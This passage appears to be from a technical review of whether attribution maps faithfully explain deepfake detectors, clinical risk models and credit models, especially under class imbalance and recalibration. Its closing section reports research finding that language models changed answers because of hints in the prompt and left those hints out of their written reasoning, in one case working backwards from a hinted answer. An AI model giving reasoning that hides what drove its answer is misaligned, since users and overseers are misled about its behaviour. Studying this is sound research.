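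CapsuleForensics, the best of the seven detectors, scored 77%, and Pu and colleagues examined its integrated-gradients maps by hand. From each video they took the face with the most confident score and marked the top 10% of its pixels. They annotated 100 faces for each of the four outcomes (fakes caught, fakes missed, real faces passed and real faces flagged) and found three patterns that differed between outcomes.

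| Pattern in the map | More common in | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recognisable feature | Faces labelled "fake", rightly or wrongly | Faces labelled "genuine" | 2.6 |
| Background | Faces labelled "genuine", rightly or wrongly | Faces labelled "fake" | 4.6 |
| Edge of the face | Genuine faces labelled "genuine" | The other three outcomes | 2.6 |

Two of the patterns follow the predicted label rather than the true one, as expected of a method that never uses the true label. They don't help a reader check a verdict, because the reader already knows what the detector predicted. The edge of the face, however, might help to separate genuine faces from missed fakes, although the comparison also included correct and incorrect "fake" verdicts.

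Pu and colleagues' odds ratio does not support their inference that a forger who added background features around a face would make CapsuleForensics about 4.6 times as likely to label it genuine. An odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities, and they did not alter any backgrounds to test the effect.

### Explaining only the fakes

In *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*, Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues (2024) altered the images but explained only fakes. They reasoned that a map for a "fake" verdict can point to the manipulated region, while a map for a "genuine" verdict would mark particular regions as unmanipulated, even though the reader expects the whole image to be unmanipulated.

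Their detector caught between 92% and 98% of the fakes in each of four categories. They divided each image into about 50 segments, took the one, two or three that a map ranked highest, and searched for faint noise that, when added to those segments, would make the detector classify the fake as genuine. A better map should make this easier. In one category, adding noise to the top three segments cut the share of fakes caught from 97.8% to 24.5% for LIME, 57.1% for Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) and 68.6% for RISE.

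LIME may have had an advantage because it worked directly with the test's segments, while the other methods' scores had to be averaged over them afterwards. The comparison also didn't include a random map. Adding noise to three random segments would presumably fool the detector sometimes too, so it's hard to tell how much of RISE's modest effect came from its ranking.

Tsigos and colleagues used noise because Gowrisankar and Thing had found that the usual ways of removing pixels, such as blanking or blurring parts of a face, distorted the face and gave unexpected results on deepfake detectors, including a rise in detection accuracy. Gowrisankar and Thing had also made the opposite choice about what to explain, computing maps for correctly classified genuine photographs. They then attacked the same regions in the fake made from each photograph. When Tsigos and colleagues ran both procedures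 on the same images, LIME ranked first under their own procedure and another method, SOBOL, ranked first under the earlier one.

The best explanation method can therefore depend on which class the researchers explain. Neither procedure includes the genuine photographs that a detector flags as fake, which is a serious gap if the detector favours one class.

### Faithfulness across 20 generators

Biswas measured how faithfulness varies with a detector's performance. His main detector, an Xception network trained on face swaps, had an AUC from 0.43 to 0.95, depending on which program generated the fakes. It performed well on most face swaps and near chance on several kinds of animated or wholly synthetic faces.

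He divided each image into an 8 × 8 grid and recorded two numbers for each of the 64 patches: its importance in the Grad-CAM map, and the change in the fake score when he removed only that patch. Faithfulness is the Spearman rank correlation between the two,

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of patches and d is the difference between a patch's two ranks (the formula assumes no ties). With four patches, if the map swaps the top two and gets the others right, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

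He chose ranks because they don't depend on how far the score can fall, which avoids the saturation problem with deletion curves. In his first analysis, he used a deletion curve, and the detector's maps appeared to get worse as its AUC rose, contrary to all his other measurements.

Across 20 generators, the detector's explanations were more faithful where its AUC was higher (r = +0.94). For two face-swap programs with AUCs of about 0.95 and 0.94, removing the patches that Grad-CAM ranked highly lowered the fake score most. For two generators with AUCs of 0.47 and 0.43, a patch's Grad-CAM importance was unrelated to the effect of removing it. Biswas concludes that when a detector has no skill, its maps are unrelated to the evidence it uses.

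This is the most direct evidence available on the question, but the correlation has at least one other possible explanation, which is low fake scores rather than low skill. The fake score before any patch was removed correlated with AUC at 0.998. On the generators where the detector did badly, it gave most of the fakes low scores, so the Grad-CAM maps for "fake" were computed on images that it classified as genuine. Since Grad-CAM discards negative evidence, such a map may have few non-zero cells to rank. The fake score and AUC are so closely correlated that no statistical adjustment could separate their effects.

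The generators also differ in many other ways. Biswas dealt with this in his calibration analysis by running a second network, trained on a different kind of forgery, on the same images. Its AUC was between 0.26 and 0.46 on fakes where the main detector's was 0.65 to 0.95. He didn't repeat this test for faithfulness, so the +0.94 is only a correlation across generators.

### Calibration on the same detectors

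Biswas also measured calibration for three detectors: Xception, a second convolutional network and a vision transformer. Before any correction, their expected calibration error (ECE) rose as AUC fell, with correlations of −0.98, −0.98 and −0.95. He then tried two ways to reduce the error with a calibrator, a function that converts a detector's scores into better probabilities. The first fitted a calibrator for each generator, using labelled images from that generator. The second fitted one calibrator on six generators that Xception handled well, then applied it unchanged to new frames from every generator, including those six. The table gives Xception's ECE on four generators, including BlendFace, which is one of the six.

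| Generator | AUC | No calibration | Calibrator fitted on this generator | Fixed calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlendFace | 0.943 | 0.081 | 0.017 | 0.040 |
| DDIM | 0.766 | 0.197 | 0.018 | 0.180 |
| DiT | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.015 | 0.432 |
| PixArt | 0.433 | 0.580 | 0.024 | 0.514 |

With labels from the matching generator, the expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.008 and 0.060 for all 61 combinations of detector and generator, whatever the AUC. About 100 labelled frames were enough. Even a detector with low AUC can have low ECE, because forecasts that barely vary can still be calibrated. With the fixed calibrator, ECE rose as AUC fell, almost as consistently as it did with no calibration (r = −0.98).

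The offset between a detector's average score and the share of fakes accounted for a median of 78% of the uncalibrated error. Fakes made up 83% of the test images, so a detector that misses most of them gives an average score well below 0.83. The correlation with AUC still held when Biswas removed this offset, and also when he balanced the classes.

An earlier version of Biswas's paper claimed that even labels from the right generator could not repair a weak detector, but that result came from the sorting artefact in his software. With the artefact, the calibrated error on PixArt was 0.265. Removing it changed the correlation between AUC and calibrated error for Xception from −0.86 to +0.01. Biswas also withdrew a claim that a single underlying factor links calibration to faithful explanations, because the correlation between the two fell to 0.12 on one network and 0.02 on the other when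 the calibrator was fitted on the right generator. The correction doesn't change the faithfulness result, which doesn't use ECE.

A low ECE is not enough reason to trust a map. A calibrator that keeps higher scores above lower ones does not change the order of the patches' effects, so it can correct a near-chance detector's probabilities without making its maps more faithful.

AUC would be a better guide, but users seldom have the labels to compute it. Biswas suggests watching the entropy of the scores in a batch, which is high when many scores are near 0.5. On Xception, entropy identified the generators with a large error under the fixed calibrator with an AUC of 0.99. The correlation between entropy and skill was much weaker on the second convolutional network (−0.38) than on the transformer (−0.95).

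The work is a single-author preprint. Its faithfulness analysis covers only the two convolutional networks, because the transformer has no suitable grid for Grad-CAM. Biswas also didn't check whether the maps change when the network's weights are random. The correlation of +0.94 is strong enough to take seriously, but it needs replication with other explanation methods.

### A detector that recognised file formats

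Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, built a detector for fake photographs in online product reviews, using 169,751 genuine photographs and 16,776 generated ones. Their first model had an area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) of 0.9999 on products absent from its training data. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.09, the share of fakes in the test set.

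The genuine photographs were all WebP files and the generated ones were all JPEGs. When Kuturin and colleagues saved the generated test images as WebP, the score fell to 0.7254. The scores of five public detectors changed by at most 0.07 under the same conversion, although these detectors already performed poorly on the images.

To fix this, the researchers saved the generated training images as WebP too. The retrained model scored 0.9976 on test images prepared the same way. But on generated images in their original format, its median fake score was 0.0004, and it caught only 24.7% of them. The genuine photographs still had traces of the review site's compression, and the model had learned to distinguish those from traces of the researchers' own compression. In a check on a few dozen files, it labelled every file that had gone through the researchers' encoder as fake, including genuine photographs.

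Giving both classes the same final compression raised PR-AUC on original files from 0.680 to 0.892, averaged over three training runs. Some of the problem remains, since a third of the images changed label at least once when the researchers saved them in eight different ways.

An explanation method could be entirely faithful to the first model and still reveal none of this. Compression leaves traces all over a picture, so the map would highlight the areas where the traces were strongest, perhaps the product itself, and removing those areas might well lower the score. A reader who saw a jar highlighted would think something was wrong with the jar. Saving the file in another format is a better test here because it changes the suspected cue everywhere at once.

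### Comparing maps with a random one

Kuturin and colleagues then asked whether any attribution map could serve as evidence when a seller or buyer disputes a verdict. At minimum, they required that removing the regions a map highlights should lower the detector's logit more than removing the regions highlighted by a map computed without using the detector.

The three control maps were random noise, a blob in the centre and the edges in the picture. Each map is measured by the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop in the logit as regions are removed in order of importance. If a logit starts at 5 and falls to 3, 2 and 1 as three regions are removed, the drops from the start are 2, 3 and 4, and the average is 3. If removing regions in a random order gives 4.5, 3.5 and 1, the average drop is 2 and the map's advantage is 1. A map passes if the 95% confidence interval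 for its average advantage over the random map lies entirely above zero. The two maps are compared on the same image, so images with unusually high or low logits do not distort the result.

The test images were real photographs in which an editing tool had changed one area, and images generated from scratch. The model from the first repair labelled 96 of 100 edited images genuine, and no map passed on them. On the better detector, which was trained on both classes with the same compression, 12 of the 15 maps from explanation methods passed on 200 edited images and 8 of 15 passed on 60 generated ones. The two control maps, centre and edge, never passed. Fewer than one pass would be expected by chance in each set.

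The table gives some of the results for the better detector. An asterisk marks an advantage whose interval includes zero.

| Map | Advantage, edited images | Advantage, generated images |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | +0.177 | +0.106 |
| Occlusion | +0.176 | +0.113 |
| Attention rollout | +0.159 | +0.078 |
| Integrated gradients | +0.119 | +0.069 |
| Grad-CAM | +0.006* | −0.042 |
| Centre blob | +0.037* | −0.058 |
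| Picture edges | +0.015* | −0.037* |

Attention rollout traces each patch's influence by multiplying the attention weights of a transformer's successive layers. Grad-CAM did no better than random on the edited images and worse than random on the generated ones. Two Grad-CAM variants also failed on both.

An interval that includes zero may only mean that the test was too imprecise, so Kuturin and colleagues do not conclude that the weaker detector's maps contain nothing. The intervals suggest that imprecision was a large part of the problem. Attention rollout had a larger advantage on the weaker detector (+0.24) than on the better one (+0.159), but the weaker detector's interval ran from −0.04 to +0.56 and was more than eight times as wide as the better detector's. Testing 100 images instead of 200 would widen an interval by a factor of only about 1.4.

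But most of the other estimates on those edited images were negative, and only two of the 11 explanation methods with usable maps had a positive average advantage. On generated images, which the same detector did react to, ten of the 11 were positive, although only two passed. Changing the images therefore made a difference even with the same detector. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because every estimate subtracts the result of the same random map, so a random map that happened to score badly would raise them all.

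### Maps without positive relevance

RISE returned maps with no positive values for the 96 edited images that the weaker detector labelled genuine. RISE scores each pixel by averaging the model's output over random masks. Kuturin and colleagues used the logit as that output, which is negative when the detector labels an image genuine. If the logit stays between −7 and −5 under every mask, every pixel's score must also fall in that range.

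A map with only negative values can still rank the pixels. A pixel with an average of −5.8 supports the "fake" class more than one with −6.1, and a deletion test can use that order. But software that displays only positive values will show a blank picture, while software that rescales the map to its own range will show a bright spot at −5.8. The blank picture arguably describes the image better when the detector has found no net evidence of a fake.

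The better detector labelled 75 of the 200 edited images as fake, but RISE produced some positive relevance on only five. So maps can be empty for images labelled fake as well as for those labelled genuine. RISE's random masks hide much of each image, and may cover enough of the edited area to make the logit negative even when it is positive for the whole image.

A software fault can also produce a blank map. One method that Kuturin and colleagues tried returned zeros on every image because the gradients it needed never reached the attention weights, so they excluded it. Without a check for blank maps, someone might have mistaken the zeros for a finding about the detector.

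### Blurring or filling with the average colour

All the advantages in the table come from tests that blurred the removed regions. Kuturin and colleagues repeated the test on the weaker detector, filling the regions with the average colour instead. The table shows the advantage over the random map for three methods that score groups of similar pixels, and for two controls.

| Map | Blur | Average colour |
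|---|---|---|
| Single regions | −0.76 | +2.36 |
| Compact region | −1.06 | +0.78 |
| Combined regions | −0.84 | +1.80 |
| Centre blob | −0.76 | +1.41 |
| Picture edges | +0.20 | −0.66 |

All five signs reversed between the two replacements, but every interval includes zero, so the reversal isn't evidence that the region maps are good under one replacement and bad under the other. The centre blob, which contains no information about the detector, also reversed. A few images dominated the averages. The map of single regions had the largest average advantage, +2.36, but beat the random map on only 53 of 120 images.

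The reversal is a reason for caution about the 12 passes on the better detector, because the researchers used only blur there. Occlusion may have had an unfair advantage, since it also works by blurring patches. Attention rollout doesn't alter the image, so its pass is harder to attribute to this overlap. Repeating the test with a replacement other than blur would still be worthwhile.

### Comparing maps with outlines

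Testing explanations seems simpler in medical imaging, because a radiologist can outline the disease. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared maps from seven attribution methods with experts' outlines of ten conditions and devices. They measured how much the highlighted area overlapped the outline and whether the map's highest point fell inside it. Other radiologists marked the same X-rays to provide a human standard for comparison.

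Grad-CAM generally located the findings better than the other six methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. The overlap tended to be better when the model was more confident.

The map's resolution may explain part of the gap for small findings. If a 100-pixel lesion lies wholly inside a 500-pixel highlighted area, the overlap (shared area divided by combined area) is only 0.2, even though the map marks the right place.

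The relation between overlap and confidence isn't direct support for Biswas, because the two results concern different things. Overlap with an outline measures whether the map marks the disease, and a faithful map won't mark it if the model used something else. Confidence also differs from accuracy. A large, obvious lesion could raise both the model's confidence and the overlap, much as large objects raised the scores in the benchmark of Osman and colleagues. A false positive has no outline, so this test can't assess the maps that a doctor would most need to question.

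Kuturin and colleagues found that overlap and faithfulness can diverge widely on edited photographs. They could apply both tests to the same maps because they had a mask of the area each editing tool was asked to change. They measured overlap by pixel average precision, which is high if the pixels inside the mask have the highest scores.

| Map | Passed the deletion test on edited images? | Pixel average precision |
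|---|---|---|
| Combined regions | Yes | 0.466 |
| Centre blob | No | 0.462 |
| Picture edges | No | 0.380 |
| Occlusion | Yes | 0.256 |
| Random | – | 0.170 |
| Token contributions | Yes | 0.138 |

The map of token contributions, which divides the transformer's pooled output among the patches, passed the deletion test on both kinds of image but matched the edits less well than random noise. The centre blob matched them about as well as any real explanation because many edits were near the centre. Its advantage came mainly from large edits. It scored 0.925 on the eight largest, compared with 0.743 for the combined regions, but 0.290 on 58 small ones, compared with 0.336.

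The masks are imperfect because an editing tool may also change pixels outside them. The median share of the changed area that lay outside the mask was 34.5% for one of the three tools and about 1% or less for the other two.

These scores also count a map the same way whether or not the detector classified the image as fake. When Kuturin and colleagues gave a zero to every image that the detector missed, the score for the combined regions fell from 0.466 to 0.200 and the score for the centre blob fell to 0.175. The lower scores are closer to what a user would get, because a map of a fake is of little use when the detector has labelled the image genuine.

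### Why a weak detector's maps can still be faithful

Biswas's result is consistent with the argument from completeness. That argument implies that an explanation can be faithful to a model whether or not the model is right, but not that Grad-CAM will provide a faithful one.

If a detector's logit is the sum of w_i·x_i over 64 patches, where x_i is a measurement of patch i and the weights w_i are random, the detector has no skill and its AUC is about 0.5. Its gradient × input map still has a faithfulness of 1 on Biswas's measure, because the score it gives patch i is w_i·x_i, exactly the amount the logit falls when that patch is set to zero.

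An occlusion map of any detector he tested would also get a perfect score on his measure if it used the same 64 patches and removed them in the same way, because the map would consist of the effects he compares it with. This is circular, so it's no reason to prefer occlusion. But it does show that the correlation of +0.94 means Grad-CAM agreed less with the effects of removing single patches as AUC fell, not that weak detectors became impossible to explain.

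There are three plausible causes for the growing disagreement.

**A nearly flat output.** If no patch has much effect on the logit, small disturbances can determine the ranking. Suppose the effect of removing a patch is the sum of the effect of losing its content and an unrelated effect of the blur or grey square that replaces it. If their standard deviations are σ_c and σ_a, a map that describes the content perfectly has an expected correlation of about

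σ_c / √(σ_c² + σ_a²)

with the measured effects. (This is the ordinary correlation, but ranks behave similarly.) For σ_c = 1 and σ_a = 0.3 it is 0.96. If the content matters only a tenth as much, it falls to 0.32, although the map is as good as before. Ranking the patches prevents saturation of the probability from distorting the result, but it can't remove this problem.

Grad-CAM averages gradients over a coarse grid and drops negative evidence. It might work well when a few regions strongly support "fake" and badly when the evidence is weak, scattered or mostly for the other class.

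The detector may respond to the unfamiliar grey square that replaces a patch, a problem that Nielsen and colleagues saw in deletion tests. The map could then be right about the original image even if the removal test indicates otherwise. Gowrisankar and Thing found that removal sometimes improved detection, which suggests that this does happen.

Biswas's data cannot separate these causes, because he used one explanation method and one way of removing patches, and skill rose together with the fake score. Kuturin and colleagues tested attention rollout and Grad-CAM with the same images and the same blur. On their better detector, attention rollout passed and Grad-CAM failed. A flat output or a misleading blur would have affected both, so Grad-CAM most likely failed there because of the method itself. However, that detector is a transformer, and Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks,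 so the failure may not carry over to Xception.

Either a flat output or the effect of blurring could explain the results on the weaker detector. The wide intervals are consistent with a flat output, because Kuturin and colleagues divide the drops by the difference between the detector's outputs for the original image and a fully blurred one. If that difference is small, minor fluctuations produce large values. The signs reverse under the other replacement, which is consistent with either cause.

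Their results also suggest that a map can be faithful even when the detector's verdict is wrong. The better detector missed 125 of the 200 edited images, yet 12 maps still beat the random one on average over all 200. That advantage could come mostly from the 75 images it caught, so a separate figure for the missed images would be useful.

An experiment like the one Biswas ran for calibration would settle more of this. It would apply Grad-CAM and several other explanation methods to two networks, one skilled and one not, on the same images, with at least two kinds of replacement and a random map for comparison. Grouping the images by fake score as well could show whether faithfulness depends on skill or only on how strongly the detector reacts.

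## Experiments that change the class balance

Detectors tested on real images differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot isolate how a bias towards one class affects an explanation. Researchers can study this more directly by training the same kind of model several times on data with different class balances. To interpret the results, they need to know why a model favours a class, because some causes only add a constant to its logit and others change which features it uses.

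### Why a model favours one class

| Cause | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold set elsewhere | A developer chooses the threshold on one collection of images, and users apply it to another | Only the cut-off, which is equivalent to a constant in the logit |
| Changed base rate in use | Half the training images were fake, but only 1 in 100 uploads is | Only the constant, if the fakes and photographs are otherwise of the same kind |
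| Resampled training set | A developer discards most of the healthy patients to equalise the classes | The constant in theory, and usually the learned weights too |
| Rare positives in training | A model sees 80 cancer cases among 13,000 patients | Both the constant and the learned weights |

A count of labels, such as 96 of 100 edited images labelled genuine, does not reveal which of these is responsible.

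If only the mix of classes changes, Bayes' rule gives the correction. The odds that a case is positive are the prior odds multiplied by how much more common its features are among positives than among negatives. A new mix changes the prior odds and nothing else. With π for the share of positives, the corrected logit is

logit_use(x) = logit_train(x) + ln[π_use/(1 − π_use)] − ln[π_train/(1 − π_train)].

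Suppose a lung cancer model, trained on equal numbers of patients with and without cancer, gives someone a probability of 0.80, which is a logit of 1.39. If 0.6% of the population has lung cancer, the correction adds the population log-odds, ln(0.006/0.994) = −5.11, and subtracts the training log-odds, ln(1) = 0. The corrected logit is −3.72, which is a probability of 2.4%. The model interpreted the patient's symptoms correctly, but its original output was based on training data in which half of the patients had cancer.

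Resampling the training data would also change only the constant if the model had unlimited data and could represent the true probabilities exactly. In practice, neither condition holds. Undersampling discards examples, and a model too simple to fit all the data will fit best where the data are densest, so changing the class balance can change its weights.

The constant cancels out of an attribution computed from the logit, as in the earlier example with b = 3. It affects attributions computed from the probability p, because the gradient of p is the gradient of the logit times p(1 − p). For the patient, the correction reduces this factor from 0.16 to 0.023, so every feature's gradient becomes about seven times smaller.

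### Lung cancer models with fewer cases

Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, trained three kinds of lung cancer model on British general-practice records: boosted decision trees (XGBoost), random forests and a small neural network. They varied the share of cancer patients in the training set between 50% and 0.6% while keeping its size the same.

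For 100 patients, they compared each model's ten most important features with those of the model trained on balanced data. Jaccard similarity is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. Rank agreement also requires a shared feature to be in the same position. Both measures fell for LIME and SHAP as cancer cases became rarer. When cancer cases made up 0.6% of the data, rank agreement was below 10% for all three kinds of model.

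Rank agreement is a strict measure. If the top feature drops to tenth place and the other nine each move up one, the Jaccard similarity is 100% but the rank agreement is zero. Rai and colleagues also don't say how well two balanced models agree. They found significant differences from the balanced model in every comparison, but that model agrees perfectly with itself, so almost any retrained model would differ significantly. The steady decline in agreement is better evidence that class balance matters.

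The SHAP values and LIME weights also got smaller. For one cancer patient, the SHAP value of smoking fell from 0.16 in the balanced XGBoost model to 0.05 in the model trained at 0.6%, and the LIME weight of age fell from 0.15 to 0.01. The constant alone may explain much of this. XGBoost's average predicted risk peaked near 0.6 for the oldest patients in the balanced model. The prior correction would reduce that peak to about 0.009, and the peak in the model trained at 0.6% was slightly above 0.015.

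The constant cannot explain why the shape of the curve changed. In the balanced XGBoost model, predicted risk rose steadily with age, but at 0.6% it rose and fell erratically. The neural network trained at 0.6% predicted the highest risk for former heavy smokers instead of current ones. Both kinds of model also lost AUC as cases became rare, while the random forest kept its AUC and fairly sensible curves. But the random forest's rank agreement was also below 10%, so a low score on that measure does not show that a model has learned something absurd.

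### Stability in credit scoring

Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragán (2024) measured how much LIME and SHAP explanations changed when they retrained XGBoost and random forest models on the same class mix. They repeated this at different default rates, which they set by resampling credit data. They found that explanations became less stable as defaults became rarer, according to Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025), who extended the experiment in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*.

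Ballegeer and colleagues followed the same resampling design on four datasets and added logistic regression and neural networks. They set the default rate in training at eight levels from 1% to 30%, keeping the number of loans fixed within each dataset. At each level they trained every model on 25 resampled sets and explained its predictions for the same 300 test loans. They used two of the 2024 study's measures:

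- The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of a feature's importance across the retrainings, divided by its mean. Importances of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 have a standard deviation of 0.10 and a mean of 0.20, so the coefficient is 0.5. The final figure averages this over all features.
- Sequential rank agreement is, despite its name, a measure of disagreement. It averages the variance of each feature's rank, counting the features that reach the top ten in at least one retraining. A feature ranked third, second and first in three retrainings has a variance of 1.

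The coefficient of variation rose for both LIME and SHAP as defaults became rarer, and for SHAP the rise was especially large when defaults fell below 5%. On the largest dataset, however, explanations also became less stable when the default rate in training was 25% or more, far above the original 6.7%. On two datasets, the SHAP rankings did not become steadily less stable as imbalance grew.

This design makes it difficult to separate the effect of the share of defaulters from the effect of their number. The smallest dataset has 1,000 loans, 300 of them defaults. After 300 loans are set aside for testing, 210 defaulters remain. Each training set contains 700 loans, so at a default rate of 1% it has only 7 defaulters. At 30%, every set includes all 210, so if the sampling is without replacement, all 25 training sets are identical. At 1%, each set contains a different handful of defaulters,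 so the explanations are likely to vary more.

The largest dataset still has about 250 defaulters at a 1% default rate, and its explanations also became less stable. This is some evidence that tiny samples aren't the only cause, but two training sets would share only about one defaulter in 30. A cleaner experiment would keep the number of defaulters fixed and add more good loans. If stability then stayed the same, the problem would be the scarcity of defaulters rather than the imbalance.

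Ballegeer and colleagues also trained models with a loss based on the cost of each mistake. Missing a defaulter costs a large part of the loan, so this training pushes predictions towards "default". The cost-sensitive neural network still ranked borrowers fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.794. But its Brier score (the mean squared error of its probabilities) was 0.258, worse than the 0.143 from predicting the average default rate for every borrower. Explanations of the cost-sensitive models varied more than those of ordinary models at every default rate. The bias this training adds depends on the size of the loan, so the result does not show that adding a constant bias makes explanations unstable.

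Some of the variation comes from the random sampling in LIME and SHAP. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) therefore measures how much explanations differ between random seeds and treats this as a noise floor. Stability also varied with model type in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), where LIME explanations on an imbalanced German credit dataset had a stability score of 0.79 for a random forest and 0.64 for LightGBM, a boosted-tree model.

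Stability is weaker than faithfulness. A model that always relies on the wrong feature can give the same explanation after every retraining, and unstable explanations may correctly describe 25 models that learned different things.

### Choosing the background for SHAP

Changing the reference set, also called the background, of a SHAP explanation can change the explanation even when the model stays the same.

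Suppose a hospital model predicts the risk of death as 0.05 + 0.5·x₁ + 0.4·x₂, where x₁ is 1 for low blood pressure and x₂ is 1 for high blood urea. Low blood pressure occurs in 10% of survivors and 90% of patients who died. High urea occurs in 20% of survivors and 30% of those who died. A patient with both has a predicted risk of 0.95.

| Background | Average prediction | Low blood pressure | High urea |
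|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors only | 0.18 | +0.45 | +0.32 |
| 10% deaths | 0.22 | +0.41 | +0.32 |
| 50% deaths | 0.40 | +0.25 | +0.30 |
| Deaths only | 0.62 | +0.05 | +0.28 |

Low blood pressure matters most in a comparison with survivors but hardly matters in a comparison with patients who died, because nearly all of them had it too. Urea matters most when the background is balanced. All four rows are correct, but a doctor who sees only the scores will not know which comparison was used.

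In *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022) argue for balancing the classes in the data used to compute explanations. They trained a neural network on intensive-care records with 21 variables and a death rate of 8.8%. The training already compensated for the imbalance by weighting deaths at 0.92 and survivals at 0.08 in the loss. The network's AUC was 0.827. They then computed SHAP values using background data with either 8.8% or 50% deaths.

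With the unbalanced background, they marked 14 "abnormal" points where a patient's SHAP value went against the general trend, such as an old patient whose age did not raise the predicted risk in the usual way. Balancing the background removed all but three. Two of those three disappeared when they also balanced the set of patients they explained, by leaving out most survivors. This second step probably did not correct anything. A patient's SHAP value depends only on the model, the background and that patient, so the two points may have disappeared because their patients were left out.

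A smoother plot also isn't necessarily more accurate. A neural network can respond to age differently in different patients, and an exact explanation would show those differences. Liu and colleagues used Deep SHAP, an approximation, so some odd points may have been errors, but they didn't compare the points with exact values.

They also tested whether the balanced setup picked more useful variables, by training new models on the highest-ranked ones.

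| Variables used | AUC, original ranking | AUC, both sets balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 0.733 | 0.747 |
| Top 5 | 0.772 | 0.775 |
| Top 8 | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| Top 12 | 0.821 | 0.821 |

The gains are small, at most 0.014, which is about the same as the margin of error on the full model's AUC. All the rankings also came from a single trained network. Even a larger gain would show only that the variables predict death well, not that the new scores describe the original network more faithfully.

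### What each repair fixes

Prior correction is the right repair when the proportions of the classes have changed but the distribution of features within each class has not. It corrects the predicted probabilities, and therefore the labels, using only the two base rates. It can't improve the AUC, and it doesn't change attributions of the logit. Ballegeer and colleagues similarly note that adjusting a model's outputs after training does not affect SHAP or LIME explanations of its raw scores. They say the same of methods that preprocess the training data, but this can't be true in general, because retraining a model on different data may change its raw scores.

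Rebalancing the training data can help a model learn about the rare class, as it seems to have done for two of the three kinds of model in the lung cancer study, but it cannot add information about positives that was never collected. The new model also needs a prior correction before anyone reads its output as a risk. Its explanations describe the new model, so they don't explain the old model's decisions.

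The best rebalancing method for explanations may depend on whether people need the order of the features or the size of their SHAP values. In *How Class Imbalance Treatments Distort SHAP Attribution Fidelity*, Kara compared six treatments in simulations. Measures based on the order of the SHAP values gave similar rankings of the treatments, but these rankings had low or negative agreement with those from measures based on the size of the errors. A treatment that puts the features in the right order may therefore still get the size of their SHAP values wrong.

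Explaining the difference between two class logits shows which class a patch favours. Suppose a patch adds 3.0 to a model's "fake" logit and 3.2 to its "genuine" logit. A map for "fake" will highlight the patch, although it favours "genuine" by 0.2. Explaining the "fake" logit minus the "genuine" logit gives the patch −0.2, which is the number relevant to choosing between the labels. A detector with a single logit already makes this comparison, so it gains nothing from the method. The method also doesn't reveal a constant bias towards one class, because the difference between the two logits' constants is itself a constant and cancels out.

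### Written explanations of a biased answer

A language model can also favour one answer because of something in the prompt. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people often read it as an explanation of the answer.

Turpin et al. (2023) tested such explanations by reordering the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on new questions, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The written explanations never mentioned the position and argued in detail for whichever answer the model had chosen, even when it was wrong.

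Later experiments used explicit hints and models trained to reason at length. Chen et al. (2025), at Anthropic, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, including several flagships of early 2026, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggested answer or information in the question's metadata. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the hinted runs, about 29%.

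Acknowledgement in those cases ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. The low rates of 2025 therefore do not hold for all models, but even the model with the highest rate failed to mention the hint in about a tenth of the cases where it mattered. The exact figures are uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same texts gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

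Someone who reads only a model's final answer will usually not learn that there was a hint. Young's keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. A keyword search cannot establish that because, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out, a model may mention a hint without using it.

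An attribution is a calculation performed on a model, while a written rationale is more output from the same model and need not include everything that affected the answer. But reasoning written before the answer can influence it, which a heat map made afterwards cannot. Researchers can test for this influence by changing or removing a step in the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

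Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lindsey et al. gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that arrived at 4, but tracing its internal computation revealed a step the derivation left out. The model had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. Attribution may give a score to a hint in the prompt, but if a model has learned in training to favour option B whatever the question, there may be no words in the prompt to highlight.

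*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a rationale can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false explanation, because a rationale is necessarily a summary and its stated steps may still have helped to produce the answer. But if the hint changed the answer, a rationale that doesn't mention it leaves out an important cause. The more reliable check is to ask the question again without the hint, or with the hint pointing to another option, and see whether the answer changes.

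## Experiments that change the calibration

Developers can correct a classifier's probabilities after training by adding a constant to its logit or by temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature T. The model becomes less confident when T is above 1 and more confident when T is below 1. Developers fit T on held-out labelled examples, usually by minimising the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln(probability given to the true class). The predicted labels stay the same because dividing by T doesn't change which logit is largest.

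### What one temperature leaves alone

For two classes, the calibrated probability is p = σ(z/T), where z is the logit and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Its gradient is

∂p/∂x_i = (1/T) · p(1 − p) · ∂z/∂x_i.

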